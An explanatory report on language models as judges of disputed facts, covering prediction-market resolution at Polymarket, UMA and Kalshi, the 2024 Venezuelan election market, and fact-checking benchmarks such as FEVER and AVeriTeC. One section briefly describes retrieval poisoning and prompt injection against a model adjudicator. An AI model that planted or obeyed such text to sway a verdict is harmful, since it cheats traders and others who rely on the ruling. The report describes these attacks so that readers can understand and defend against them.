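# Language Models as Judges of Disputed Facts: How Reliable They Are and How They Can Be Manipulated

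## What it means for a language model to settle a disputed fact

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. Many can now search the web, and developers have begun to try using them to decide disputed questions of fact, which only people used to do. Examples include who won an election that both sides claim, whether an army has taken a certain town, and whether a viral claim is true.

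An adjudicator is a person, group or system whose verdict on a disputed fact other people act on. Courts and insurers' claims desks are adjudicators. A chatbot becomes one when somebody takes its answer as final and acts on it.

Prediction markets show the job most clearly, because their operators write the question down in advance, attach money to it and publish the verdict. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out according to what happens in the world. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not, so traders often read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, handled more than $33 billion of trading in 2025.

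An oracle is the mechanism that reports an event's outcome to the market. It applies a resolution rule, the written text that defines what counts as "yes" and "no". The rule usually names a resolution source, which is the website, agency, map or news report used to decide the question.

### An election with two winners

In Venezuela's presidential election on 28 July 2024, the incumbent, Nicolás Maduro, faced Edmundo González Urrutia, the candidate of the main opposition alliance. Polymarket had opened a market on whether Maduro would win. The forum post *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* quotes the market's resolution rule, under which the primary source would be "official information from Venezuela, however a consensus of credible reporting will also suffice."

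Shortly after midnight the National Electoral Council (CNE), the state body that runs elections, declared Maduro the winner by 51.2% to 44.2%. It gave no figures for individual polling stations and blamed a cyberattack. But Venezuelan voting machines print tally sheets, and party agents have a right to copies. The opposition collected sheets from more than 80% of the machines and put them online. According to The Carter Center's *Center Finds Democracy Thwarted in Venezuela*, the sheets showed González with 67%. The government called the sheets false and opened an investigation of opposition figures, including González, CBS News reported.

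The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observers in the country, judged in *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) that the sheets showed a clear González victory. Its teams visited only 68 polling stations, so its judgment rests far more on the sheets than on what the observers saw. They watched the count at seven stations, and party agents received their paper copies at all seven. The CNE cancelled three audits that could have tested its claim of a cyberattack.

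So official information pointed to Maduro, and credible reporting pointed to the opposition. The rule allowed for both but did not cover conflicts between them.

### From the question to the consequence

A language model settling this market would start with the question and the rule. It has to identify the condition for "yes", the sources that count, the deadline, and any default outcome. The Venezuelan rule had a default that a hasty reader could miss. If the result was still unknown at the end of 2024, the market would settle as "No", against Maduro.

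The next step is retrieval, in which a system searches for documents and passes them to the model. In Kota's experiments, the software sent one query per question to a search engine and gave the models the titles, dates and extracts of at most ten sources. A model in that position can't see anything else on the web, so if the search misses the tally sheets, the model reaches its verdict without them.

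The model must next weigh its evidence. For Venezuela, that would be the CNE's announcement, the sheets, the observers' statements, the positions of foreign governments and many news stories, most of which repeat one another. Counting documents is a poor method here because fifty articles that relay the CNE's percentage provide only one piece of evidence, the CNE's own claim.

The model then gives a verdict or abstains, meaning it declines to decide because the evidence does not settle the question. A system can also pass the case to people, which is called escalation. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. An accuracy figure can mislead without the coverage figure, since a system can look very accurate by deciding the easy cases and escalating the rest.

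Declining to decide the outcome of a prediction market usually favors some bettors over others. Under the Venezuelan market's default rule, everyone who bet against Maduro would have been paid if the result could not be established. Manifold, another prediction site, sometimes voids an ambiguous market instead. According to the forum post, voiding is acceptable for someone with a single bet but can badly hurt someone with linked positions across several markets.

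Many systems add a challenge period, during which others can object before the verdict takes effect. The verdict then leads to a payout, a public label on a claim, or a decision on an insurance policy. Some of these are easier to undo than others. An editor can correct a label the next morning, but money is hard to recover once a trader has cashed in winning contracts.

Settling a disputed fact is easy to confuse with forecasting, partly because researchers use the same market questions to study both. A forecaster estimates how likely an event is before it happens, and Kota notes that the central test is calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Someone who gave Maduro a 75% chance the week before the vote could defend that number whichever way the election went. An adjudicator has to establish what happened and ordinarily pays one side in full. Kota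 places that task closer to fact verification, as in FEVER, a benchmark in which a system retrieves evidence for a claim and then classifies it.

Researchers also use language models to grade the quality of text, for example to pick the more helpful of two answers. They often call this "LLM as a judge", which is easy to confuse with judging disputed facts. Doing well at grading text is weak evidence that a model can settle facts. When a model grades text, most of the information it needs is in the text itself, and the usual standard is what human readers would prefer. To settle a disputed fact, the model has to find evidence, and it should favor a true report over a false one even when the false one is better written.

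### How Polymarket and Kalshi reach a verdict

Polymarket sends most of its questions to UMA, a blockchain protocol that runs an "optimistic oracle", which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it in time. According to Polymarket's documentation, a proposer picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer becomes final, and the proposer recovers the bond and earns a reward. Anyone who objects must post a bond of the same size. After a first objection, a new proposal can be made, with its own window for objections. If someone disputes that proposal too, anyone can submit evidence on the chat service Discord for a day or two, and then the holders of UMA's token vote on the answer. A question that goes to a vote takes four to six days to settle.

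Only holders who have staked their tokens (locked them up as a deposit) can vote. According to UMA, they have 24 hours to cast secret votes and another 24 to reveal them. An outcome needs at least 65% of the staked tokens to win, and there is also a quorum of five million tokens, according to Polymarket Guide. Stakers who voted with the minority or did not vote forfeit part of their stake to the majority.

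UMA calls this a Schelling point mechanism, after the idea that people who cannot confer tend to converge on the most obvious answer. Voters earn rewards by matching the majority, so they do best by reporting the truth as long as the truth is the obvious answer. If a rule can be read two ways, there may be two obvious answers, and a voter's safest course is to guess which one the others will choose. UMA relies on the token's price to deter attackers from buying the vote. Unstaking takes a week, and the protocol's designers expect the token to lose much of its value during that week if attackers have forced through a false result.

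UMA says its oracle settles 99.8% of requests without a vote. Disputes are more common than votes, and UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives a dispute rate of about 1.3%. The number of disputes is growing with the market. When *Strange Judges* appeared in 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had already been disputed that year, more than in all of 2025.

Because so few proposals are disputed, the proposers settle nearly every question. In August 2025 UMA limited proposing on Polymarket's questions to a whitelist of addresses with at least 20 recent proposals and an accuracy above 95%, though anyone can still dispute a proposal. Polymarket still tells its users that anyone can propose. Thirty-seven addresses qualified, and over the previous three months 99.7% of their proposals had been right, compared with 85.8% of everyone else's. "Right" here presumably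 means that the proposal matched the final settlement. UMA also reported that some people had urged newcomers to make bad proposals and then disputed them for profit.

Some of what decides a case lies outside the rule. Polymarket can publish a clarification after trading has begun, and voters are supposed to take it into account. It did this when traders disagreed about whether the American capture of Maduro in January 2026 was an "invasion". DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'* quotes the clarification, which required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela." Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* also describes an informal precedent of tending to settle early once a market trades near 99.8%, so a price that is supposed to depend on the verdict can also help cause it.

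Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, has its own staff decide outcomes instead of token holders. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes the decision-maker as "a staff member with good judgment." The company applies the contract's terms to data from the source agency named in the contract. This takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains that traders can request settlement but cannot compel it, and that a board committee can make binding decisions in ambiguous cases.

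Kalshi's staff can also decline to pick a winner. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a case in which the company invoked a clause on unresolved outcomes and divided the money, so that $20 worth of "No" contracts returned $14.80. A trader who had backed "Yes" complained to the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The commission did not intervene and noted that such markets have their own rules.

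A language model can help settle a question only when the answer depends on interpreting words or weighing reports. Some questions don't require that judgment. For example, software settles a Polymarket contract on whether bitcoin will rise over the next hour by comparing two average prices from a data feed run by Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchains.

### What happened, what the rule requires, what the source announced

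The Venezuelan market took nine days to settle. Before the vote, traders put Maduro's chances at 75 to 80%, and the price jumped to 95% after the CNE's announcement, according to Rekt News' *Hedging Bets*. The betting site first showed Maduro as the winner, and that verdict then went under review, CriptoNoticias reported. Maduro's price stood at 75% on 2 August and 57% on 5 August. On 6 August, with $6.15 million bet, the market settled with González as the winner.

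By August, traders were basing those prices on how they thought UMA's voters would interpret a sentence, and no longer on who they thought had won more votes. The forum post's author suspected that one fall, to 63%, came from a United States government statement that González had won, although that government is not an official Venezuelan source.

The case raises three questions, about an event, a public statement and a text. The tally sheets are strong evidence that González won the vote. Nobody disputes that the CNE announced Maduro as the winner. Informed readers disagree about which outcome the text of the rule required. The post's author leaned towards Maduro because of the word "primary" but thought the wording unclear. A commenter replied that official information plainly came first. But the phrase "will also suffice" can be read to mean that credible reporting is enough by itself,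 and the tally sheets were arguably official information, since the state's own machines had printed them.

Other platforms used different rules for the same election. One Manifold market would settle in favor of whoever the CNE declared the winner. Under that rule, "Maduro" is the correct verdict even for an adjudicator who is certain that he lost. The rule at Metaculus, a forecasting site, cited the CNE's official results "or other credible sources", and the site settled the question in favor of Maduro.

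This matters for every test of a language model on settled markets. Testers compare the model's verdict with a reference label, the answer that the test treats as correct, and report an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the two match. A model that answered "Maduro" would be marked wrong under Polymarket's settlement and right under Metaculus's, even though its understanding of what happened in Venezuela would be the same. When labels come from contested settlements, the agreement rate measures how well a model predicts a particular institution's reading of its own rule, which may be useful to know but is different from how often the model is right.

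Careful drafting reduces the judgment needed to settle a question. Polymarket's rule for the 2024 American presidential election required the Associated Press, Fox News and NBC to call the race for the same candidate, and otherwise waited for the inauguration (Lake, 2024, *Polymarket users who bet on the presidential election might not see payouts*). A clerk could apply this rule, because the drafters had replaced the question of who won with one about what three news organizations reported, and had specified what to do if they disagreed.

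People disagree about how much the hard cases matter. One commenter on the forum post thought it fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute, since traders can price in much of that risk. The author replied that ambiguity is concentrated in controversial events, where people most need an arbiter they can trust, while markets on uncontroversial events settle cleanly. A later reply gave a much lower rate, perhaps three to ten ambiguous settlements a year among more than a thousand Polymarket markets. At either rate, an average accuracy figure will mostly reflect performance on easy questions.

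### Where a verdict can go wrong

Many errors happen without any manipulation, for example when a rule depends on a word that its drafters never defined. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a 2025 Polymarket question about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Traders put more than $200 million into the question, then disagreed about whether a dark jacket with roughly matching trousers counted as a suit.

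Dates can also be hard to settle. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay on a venture capital investor's site, describes a market on when a United States government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency website that the rule relied on did not change until the 13th, so traders who had picked the 12th lost. Models also make mistakes with dates. According to Kota, they are weak at date arithmetic and at telling whether a document was written before or after the event it seems to describe.

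A model can also search too early. On the night of 28 July, it would have found the CNE's announcement but few of the tally sheets. Even with good documents, a model can weigh them badly or invent something. Kota separates inventions that contradict the source from those that no source can confirm. The second kind is harder for a reviewer to catch because there is no passage to check it against.

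People can also interfere deliberately at the same places. They can tamper with the resolution source, as someone allegedly did by editing an online map that decided a market on territory in Ukraine. In the Venezuelan case, the official source was itself responsible for what the Carter Center called an "apparent falsification of the outcome", and its aim was to keep a president in office, not to influence the market.

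An attacker who cannot alter the source may instead try retrieval poisoning, which means planting false or slanted documents for a system to find in its searches and rely on. The a16z crypto essay considers planted stories expensive to place in major outlets but potentially feasible in smaller ones. Prompt injection is text in a document that a model treats as an instruction instead of as evidence. A planted article with a false election result could also fool a human reader, but an injected instruction works because a language model receives both instructions and evidence as text and may fail to distinguish them. One document can carry both attacks. Researchers measure either kind by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the verdict the attacker wanted.

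People with a stake in the outcome may also try to influence the adjudicator. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that found some of the UMA holders who ruled on Polymarket disputes had positions in the same markets. A model owns no tokens, which is part of the appeal of a16z crypto's proposal to lock a specific model into each contract, but whoever chooses the model, writes its instructions or picks its sources may still have a stake.

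### Models at work in late 2026

On the large prediction markets, language models mostly assist in reaching verdicts, and people have the final say. Morgan reports in *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%* that UMA has a bot that proposes answers to Polymarket questions, and that people can still dispute its answers. An optimistic oracle accepts any proposal that nobody challenges, so the bot's answer becomes the verdict unless someone disputes it.

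Kalshi uses a model at the start of the process and leaves settlement to its staff. Its internal agent Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, tests the wording of contracts, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. Such a tool might have flagged the Venezuelan rule before anyone bet on it.

Chainlink has studied language models as oracles for prediction markets and for parametric insurance, which pays out automatically when a defined event such as a storm or a flight delay occurs. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* presents this as early work on systems that are not yet reliable. A 2026 hackathon prototype on Chainlink's list of projects goes further. Token holders would hand their UMA votes to a shared vault, and a committee of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek would read the rule and the latest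 news and decide how to cast all the votes.

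## What fact-checking benchmarks measure

A fact-checking benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers, called reference labels. Each case starts with a claim, such as "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." The system receives evidence or has to find it, then gives a verdict, which the testers compare with the reference label. Researchers usually call the share of verdicts that match "accuracy".

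### From Wikipedia sentences to real claims

*FEVER* (2018) set the pattern for later benchmarks. Annotators rewrote sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages into claims, some of them false. Other annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" and marked the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label. According to *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart, FEVER has 185,445 claims, and 87% of them can be checked using a single page. The best system in the original paper scored 31.87%.

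*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes how the organisers of the first competition reviewed evidence that the annotators had missed but the entrants' systems had found, and added it to the test set. FEVER has a more fundamental limit. It uses only Wikipedia as a source and treats it as true, so it doesn't test whether a system can assess whether its evidence is reliable.

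*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is closer to real disputes. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators turned each investigation into a few questions and answers, with a web source for each answer. For the greenhouse claim, they recorded that American emissions were 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, and that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.4% in 2018.

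The reference label for that claim is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which AVeriTeC adds to FEVER's three labels. It covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out. An adjudicator would want to distinguish between them. Sources disagree about the Venezuelan election, while the greenhouse claim is selectively true, and a market with a carefully written rule could settle it fairly easily.

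### Why the score also requires evidence

A system can match many of a benchmark's labels without checking anything. Journalists mostly choose false claims to investigate, so a program that always answered "refuted" would match 62% of the labels on AVeriTeC's original test claims. It would match 61% on the 500 development claims, where *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, working without evidence, matched only 53.2%.

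Models can also support a correct verdict with invented evidence. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT about a claim on the vitamins in dandelion greens, it gave the correct verdict but cited a statement that the United States Department of Agriculture never made. In a system with a challenge period, an invented source is a serious defect even when the verdict is right, because people who might object have no real source to examine.

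AVeriTeC gives credit for a verdict only if the system has also found adequate evidence, which in practice means evidence that resembles the annotators'. This resemblance proved difficult to measure. The original method compared wording, with a recommended cut-off score of 0.25. When two sets of annotators worked separately on the same claims, the similarity between their evidence averaged 0.22, below the cut-off. Two pieces of valid evidence can share few words. For example, one annotator might show that South Africans drink a lot by giving the country's rank in Africa, and another by giving litres per person.

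For the 2025 competition the organisers switched to a method called Ev2R, in which a language model breaks the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks each one against what the system found:

recall = reference facts that the system's evidence supports ÷ all reference facts

A correct verdict counts only if the system's recall of the annotators' evidence is above 0.5. If that evidence contains four facts, the system must find at least three to get credit.

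The ranking of systems depends on the scoring method. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's own paper, lists the 2025 results under both the old and new scores. Under the old score, the winner would have come fifth of the seven systems listed, and the organisers' simple baseline would have come first. The new score deserves more trust because it has a moderate correlation, about 0.4, with human ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system covered, while the old score had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence. The organisers found one case in which a system's evidence gave different numbers from the annotators' but still scored well because the wording was similar.

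### Results on AVeriTeC in 2025 and 2026

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, in which the winner scored 63%. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year later the team CTU AIC won with 33.17%, using Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba.

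The lower score reflects changes to the test rather than worse systems. The organisers had changed the evidence score, collected 1,000 new claims from 2024, and required every system to run on a single graphics card in under a minute per claim. When they replaced Qwen3 with GPT-4o in the winning system, without adjusting the system to suit it, the score fell to 26.9%. The 33% therefore measures what small models could do under tight limits in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about the strongest models of that year and weaker still about those of late 2026.

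The scores for each label are more informative.

| Reference label | Share of 2025 test claims | Winner's score | Average of the seven teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 71.9% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Supported | 22.2% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 1.7% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The last row covers 17 claims, so the winner's score of 0.06 means it got credit for one. Five of the seven teams got no credit for any of them. Some teams had stopped their systems from using the two rare labels, a sensible strategy for winning when nearly three quarters of the competition's claims are "refuted".

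*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) reports that the 2026 competition switched to claims that combine an image with text and drew six final entries. Because of the switch, its scores do not continue the earlier series. The newest results for text claims come from separate studies, and most of these report verdict agreement without the evidence condition, which makes the scores look much better. HerO, the runner-up in 2024, reaches 75.2% on the development claims when only its verdicts count.

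*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested one open model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims from FEVER, its sequel FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC. When the model searched small collections that held only annotated evidence, which made the right passage easy to find, it matched 65.0% of the AVeriTeC labels. When it had to search the full collections, its agreement with the labels fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and letting it search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

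Finding the evidence did not guarantee a right answer either. With the small stores, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite label, and in 33 of those cases the model had the complete evidence. In 15 of those 33, the model itself abstained. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, which the software's safety checks then overturned. For example, one FEVER claim said that Labor Day cannot honor what workers have contributed to the country. The model found the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly that the claim was false, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, the software changed the answer to "not enough information". Such checks stop some bad verdicts, but on AVeriTeC they lowered the agreement rate by six points.

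### How an average hides the conflicting cases

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, of which 720 are refuted, 220 supported, 40 lacking in evidence and 20 conflicting. A model gets 95% of the refuted and supported claims right (684 and 209), half of those lacking evidence (20), and none of the conflicting ones. Its agreement rate is 91.3%. If its developers taught it to recognize every conflicting claim, the rate would rise only to 93.3%, a gain that a reader could easily attribute to noise.

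On 100 disputes that people have fought over, 60 conflicting and 40 clear, the original model would get 38 right. Only the mix of cases has changed, and the new mix is closer to what reaches an adjudicator after someone has objected. An average that weights all four labels equally, 60% in this example, gives a better warning of this result.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured this weakness directly in recent models. Xu tested them on 150 AVeriTeC claims labeled conflicting, 35 with too little evidence, and 100 that were plainly supported or refuted. The models were given the annotators' evidence, so they had both sides without having to search.

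| Model | Right on clear claims | Right on conflicting claims | Picked a side on conflicting claims | Picked a side with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 61% | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 63% | 30% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 79% | 37% | 48% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 68% | 72% | 21% | 20% |

These figures are favorable because the instructions explained at length when to answer "conflicting", told the models not to force such cases into a verdict, and gave three worked examples. When the instructions only named the four labels, every model picked a side on 59 to 64% of the conflicting claims. However, Xu switched off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning, and they might do better with it on.

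The models could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu showed them the same evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both, with quotations, for 29 of the 44 claims with conflicting evidence on which it had picked a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The test did not work reliably on the other two models. Better search cannot fix this kind of error in an adjudicator, because the model already has all the evidence.

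Two common safeguards, majority voting and confidence thresholds, offered limited protection. Xu also ran a panel of three older models that decided by majority. It wrongly picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, and in about half of those cases one member had declined to take a side but was outvoted. The panel's stated confidence averaged 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it was right to pick one, so a confidence threshold that removed these errors would also discard many good verdicts.

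Caution can also lower a model's score. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 300 AVeriTeC claims with fixed evidence. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a model from the same family three times its size judged only 156 correctly. The larger model abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, the systems still decided 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since a model can recall facts from training, but the documents did not support them.

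### Tests with live search

For search-equipped models, developers mostly quote a different kind of test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google suite that includes FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions that take several steps to answer. A typical question gives a drug's database number and asks in which month of 2017 the European regulator granted the drug a special status. All models use the same search engine, and another model grades their answers.

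In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with 83.8%, ahead of GPT-5 with 77.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus with 73.2%. The order depends on how one treats abstention. Claude declined to answer 16.9% of the questions and Gemini only 4.4%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 88.2% right and Gemini 87.6%. For an adjudicator that can escalate cases to people, the two models were about equally reliable, but Claude answered fewer questions. By March 2026 a newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had reached 85.56%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

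These results show that models can find obscure facts on the open web, but they are almost no evidence of how models handle disputes, because the builders removed disputed questions. Three human raters checked each question, and it stayed in the set only if all three found the answer correct, found no other possible answer, and thought the answer unlikely to change within five years. A question such as "Who won the Venezuelan election?" would probably have been removed. In a companion test of models' memory, raters were told to mark an answer as inaccurate if they found the topic to be disputed.

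### Where the reference labels come from

AVeriTeC also excluded claims on which annotators kept disagreeing. Its labels come from annotators employed by the data company Appen, not from the fact-checking organisations. One annotator read the published fact-check, gathered evidence and chose a verdict. A second annotator saw only the claim and the evidence, and also chose a verdict. If the verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If the verdicts still differed, AVeriTeC dropped the claim. About a quarter of the claims it kept had needed the second round.

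To see how stable the labels were, the builders had other annotators redo 100 claims. Agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four labels, that corresponds to the same verdict on about 71 claims in 100. Fleiss' kappa, another version, was 0.503. These figures cover hired annotators who had the same training, so they don't show how often professional fact-checking organisations would agree with one another. If people repeating the exercise match 71% of the time, a system that matches 75% of the labels may be partly learning the annotators' habits, which is a reason for caution about small differences at the top of a table.

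The conflicting label is probably the least reliable. Xu points out that nobody has published separate agreement figures for it, and that the overall figure could look respectable even if annotators often disagreed about this label. Xu began a human review of the conflicting claims but did not complete it. In some of the cases where a model "picked a side", the model may therefore have been right and the label wrong.

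*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for bad labels in existing benchmarks by running several models on them and picking out examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Other models and then people examined the reasoning. The paper corrected the errors they found and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate set. The method is efficient, but it can't catch a mistake that the annotators and all the models share.

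A shared mistake is most likely when everyone relies on the same authority. Suppose a minister quotes an official unemployment figure in March, and the statistics office admits in June that the figure was wrong. AVeriTeC's annotators could use only documents from before the claim, so they would label it "supported", and the label would stay because the test set does not change. A model would then lose a point for finding the June correction and gain one for repeating the March figure. AVeriTeC acknowledges that its labels "relate only to the evidence recovered by annotators". A benchmark of this design therefore rewards trust in official sources even when that trust is misplaced, as it was in Venezuela.

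### When the answer is already online

The restriction on dates is meant to keep a system that searches the web from finding the published fact-check from which the testers took the label. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimated that, even with the restriction, about 6% of the answers in their development set came from fact-checking sites, usually because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier.

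Published verdicts leak into the test much more when the models' search is unrestricted. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight. Standard models without search scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and in 72% of the answers that cited any page. Much of the improvement may have come from looking up the verdict.

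The same study found that models did far better, up to 0.90, when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to good information. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, since each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the first three results 96% of the time. It is good evidence that a model can find and apply an earlier ruling when a viral claim recurs, which is useful but doesn't help with new disputes that have no earlier ruling.

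Models may also have learned the answers during training. Akhtar and colleagues estimate that Qwen3's training data runs to March 2025, which is after every claim in their 2025 test set. Testers can reduce this problem by using newer claims, but models trained later may have seen those claims too.

### How cooperative the test conditions are

Systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition searched a prepared store of about 1,000 web addresses per claim rather than the web itself. The organisers had filled these stores partly by running searches based on the annotators' own questions and answers. In a sample of 20 claims, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6, while the organisers' full procedure found it for 19. The organisers then added the annotators' source documents to every store, so that every claim had its evidence. A live adjudicator starts with the claim and does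 not know the answer, so its position is closer to that of the claim-only search.

The organisers added distractions to the stores by running extra searches with names, dates and events changed, which returned irrelevant pages about similar things. Some of the evidence may also be poor. In the original dataset, 85 answers cite sites that appear on lists of known sources of misinformation, though sometimes for good reason, as when a fact-checker traces a rumor to its origin. But nobody wrote a page to change a verdict in the test, and nobody stood to gain if a system got a claim wrong.

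A good score under these conditions is evidence that a model can read honest documents and tell what they establish, which an adjudicator must be able to do. It doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, and there is no reason to expect a model's ranking on AVeriTeC to hold when someone has edited the resolution source. Other researchers have built tests for such cases, some with planted evidence and some from settled markets. The 2023 and 2025 AVeriTeC papers both warn that their datasets and models "are not intended for truth-telling", and give automated content moderation as an example of a use to avoid.

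## Tests on prediction-market questions that had already been settled

Settled prediction markets provide thousands of questions, each with a written rule, a deadline and a recorded outcome. Researchers can give a model the question and rule without the outcome, supply evidence or let it search, and compare its verdict with the platform's settlement. This test is closer to an adjudicator's work than a fact-checking benchmark is, because the model has to apply a rule written for bettors with money at stake. However, the answers used to score the model are the platforms' own settlements, which can conflict, as they did over Venezuela.

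### Sports results and everything else

In March 2025 Chainlink published a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,660 settled outcomes from Polymarket. The model first rewrote each question to make its dates explicit. A search service such as Perplexity then found sources, and the software collected the full text of the cited pages. The model read those pages, wrote out its reasoning and chose an outcome.

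The system matched the settlement in 89.3% of cases, which leaves about 178 mismatches. It matched 99.7% of outcomes in sports, 85.0% in cryptocurrency and 84.3% in politics, so the overall figure depends heavily on the share of sports questions in the sample.

Chainlink attributes many of the errors to the system's difficulty with time. The system had trouble with questions such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, which requires a count that journalists rarely publish. It also had trouble working out which of two announcements came first. Chainlink reports that rewriting the questions with explicit dates helped, but does not say how much.

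Parts of the design probably made the result look better than it should. Chainlink used only markets with more than $100,000 of trading, which tend to get more news coverage than small ones. As Kota points out, it also did not remove events that GPT-4o might have learned about in training. Chainlink describes no date limit on the search, so some of the pages may have reported how the market had settled. The company also has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells oracle services.

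Kota's replay had tighter controls. It used 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed in May 2025 or later, a date chosen to fall after the models' training. Every model received the same documents for each question, and software removed anything published more than a day after the settlement. Kota's best method, a vote among three models, matched 83.4% of the settlements.

| Type of question | Chainlink (Polymarket) | Kota's best method (Kalshi) |
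|---|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| Politics | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% | 66.1% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 83.4% |

Kota suggests that the gap in sports may arise because Kalshi's questions include season-long and conditional outcomes, while Chainlink's were mostly simple game results. Among the larger categories, Kota's method did worst on questions about companies, matching 58% of 50 settlements. Across the whole sample, always answering "No" would match 59% of the settlements. The 1,189 questions come from 703 separate markets, since Kalshi often splits one market into several yes-or-no contracts. Counting each market once lowers the best method's agreement rate slightly, to 81.9%.

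The cryptocurrency result is partly due to the limits of web search. A price feed can immediately show whether bitcoin was above $80,000 on a certain day, but a web search is more likely to return commentary, forecasts and prices from other days.

### A bot that checks its answers against the odds

UMA built its Optimistic Truth Bot around that difference. An earlier prototype that scraped web pages for evidence was only about 60% accurate, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) describes the newer system's three layers.

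A router sorts the questions and sends them to "solvers". For a price or a score, the solver writes a short script that fetches the number directly from a source such as the exchange Binance. For open questions, the solver is Perplexity, which must cite its sources, and the software deletes any sentence that lacks a link. If the classification is uncertain, the router uses both solvers. An overseer then checks the answer and can send it back with a note on what to fix. After four failed rounds, the overseer marks the market "too early", and the system waits five minutes before trying again.

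By June 2025 the bot had processed more than 3,000 markets. UMA (2025), in *UMA's AI Experiment*, reports that it got about 78% of them right, or 95% excluding cases that ended in "too early" or a 50-50 split. The bot got 99.3% of sports and asset-price markets right. It got 72% right on "mention markets", which ask how often somebody will say a certain word, again excluding "too early" cases. To settle a mention market, the bot has to find the right video and a usable transcript, then count how often the word was said.

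UMA attributes the gap between 78% and 95% to the bot's caution, which is reasonable in an adjudicator. But the 95% is hard to interpret because UMA does not say what share of the markets that figure covers. If the bot failed in every case that UMA left out, the share would be about 82%, because 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78. If the bot got half of those cases right, the share would be only about 62%.

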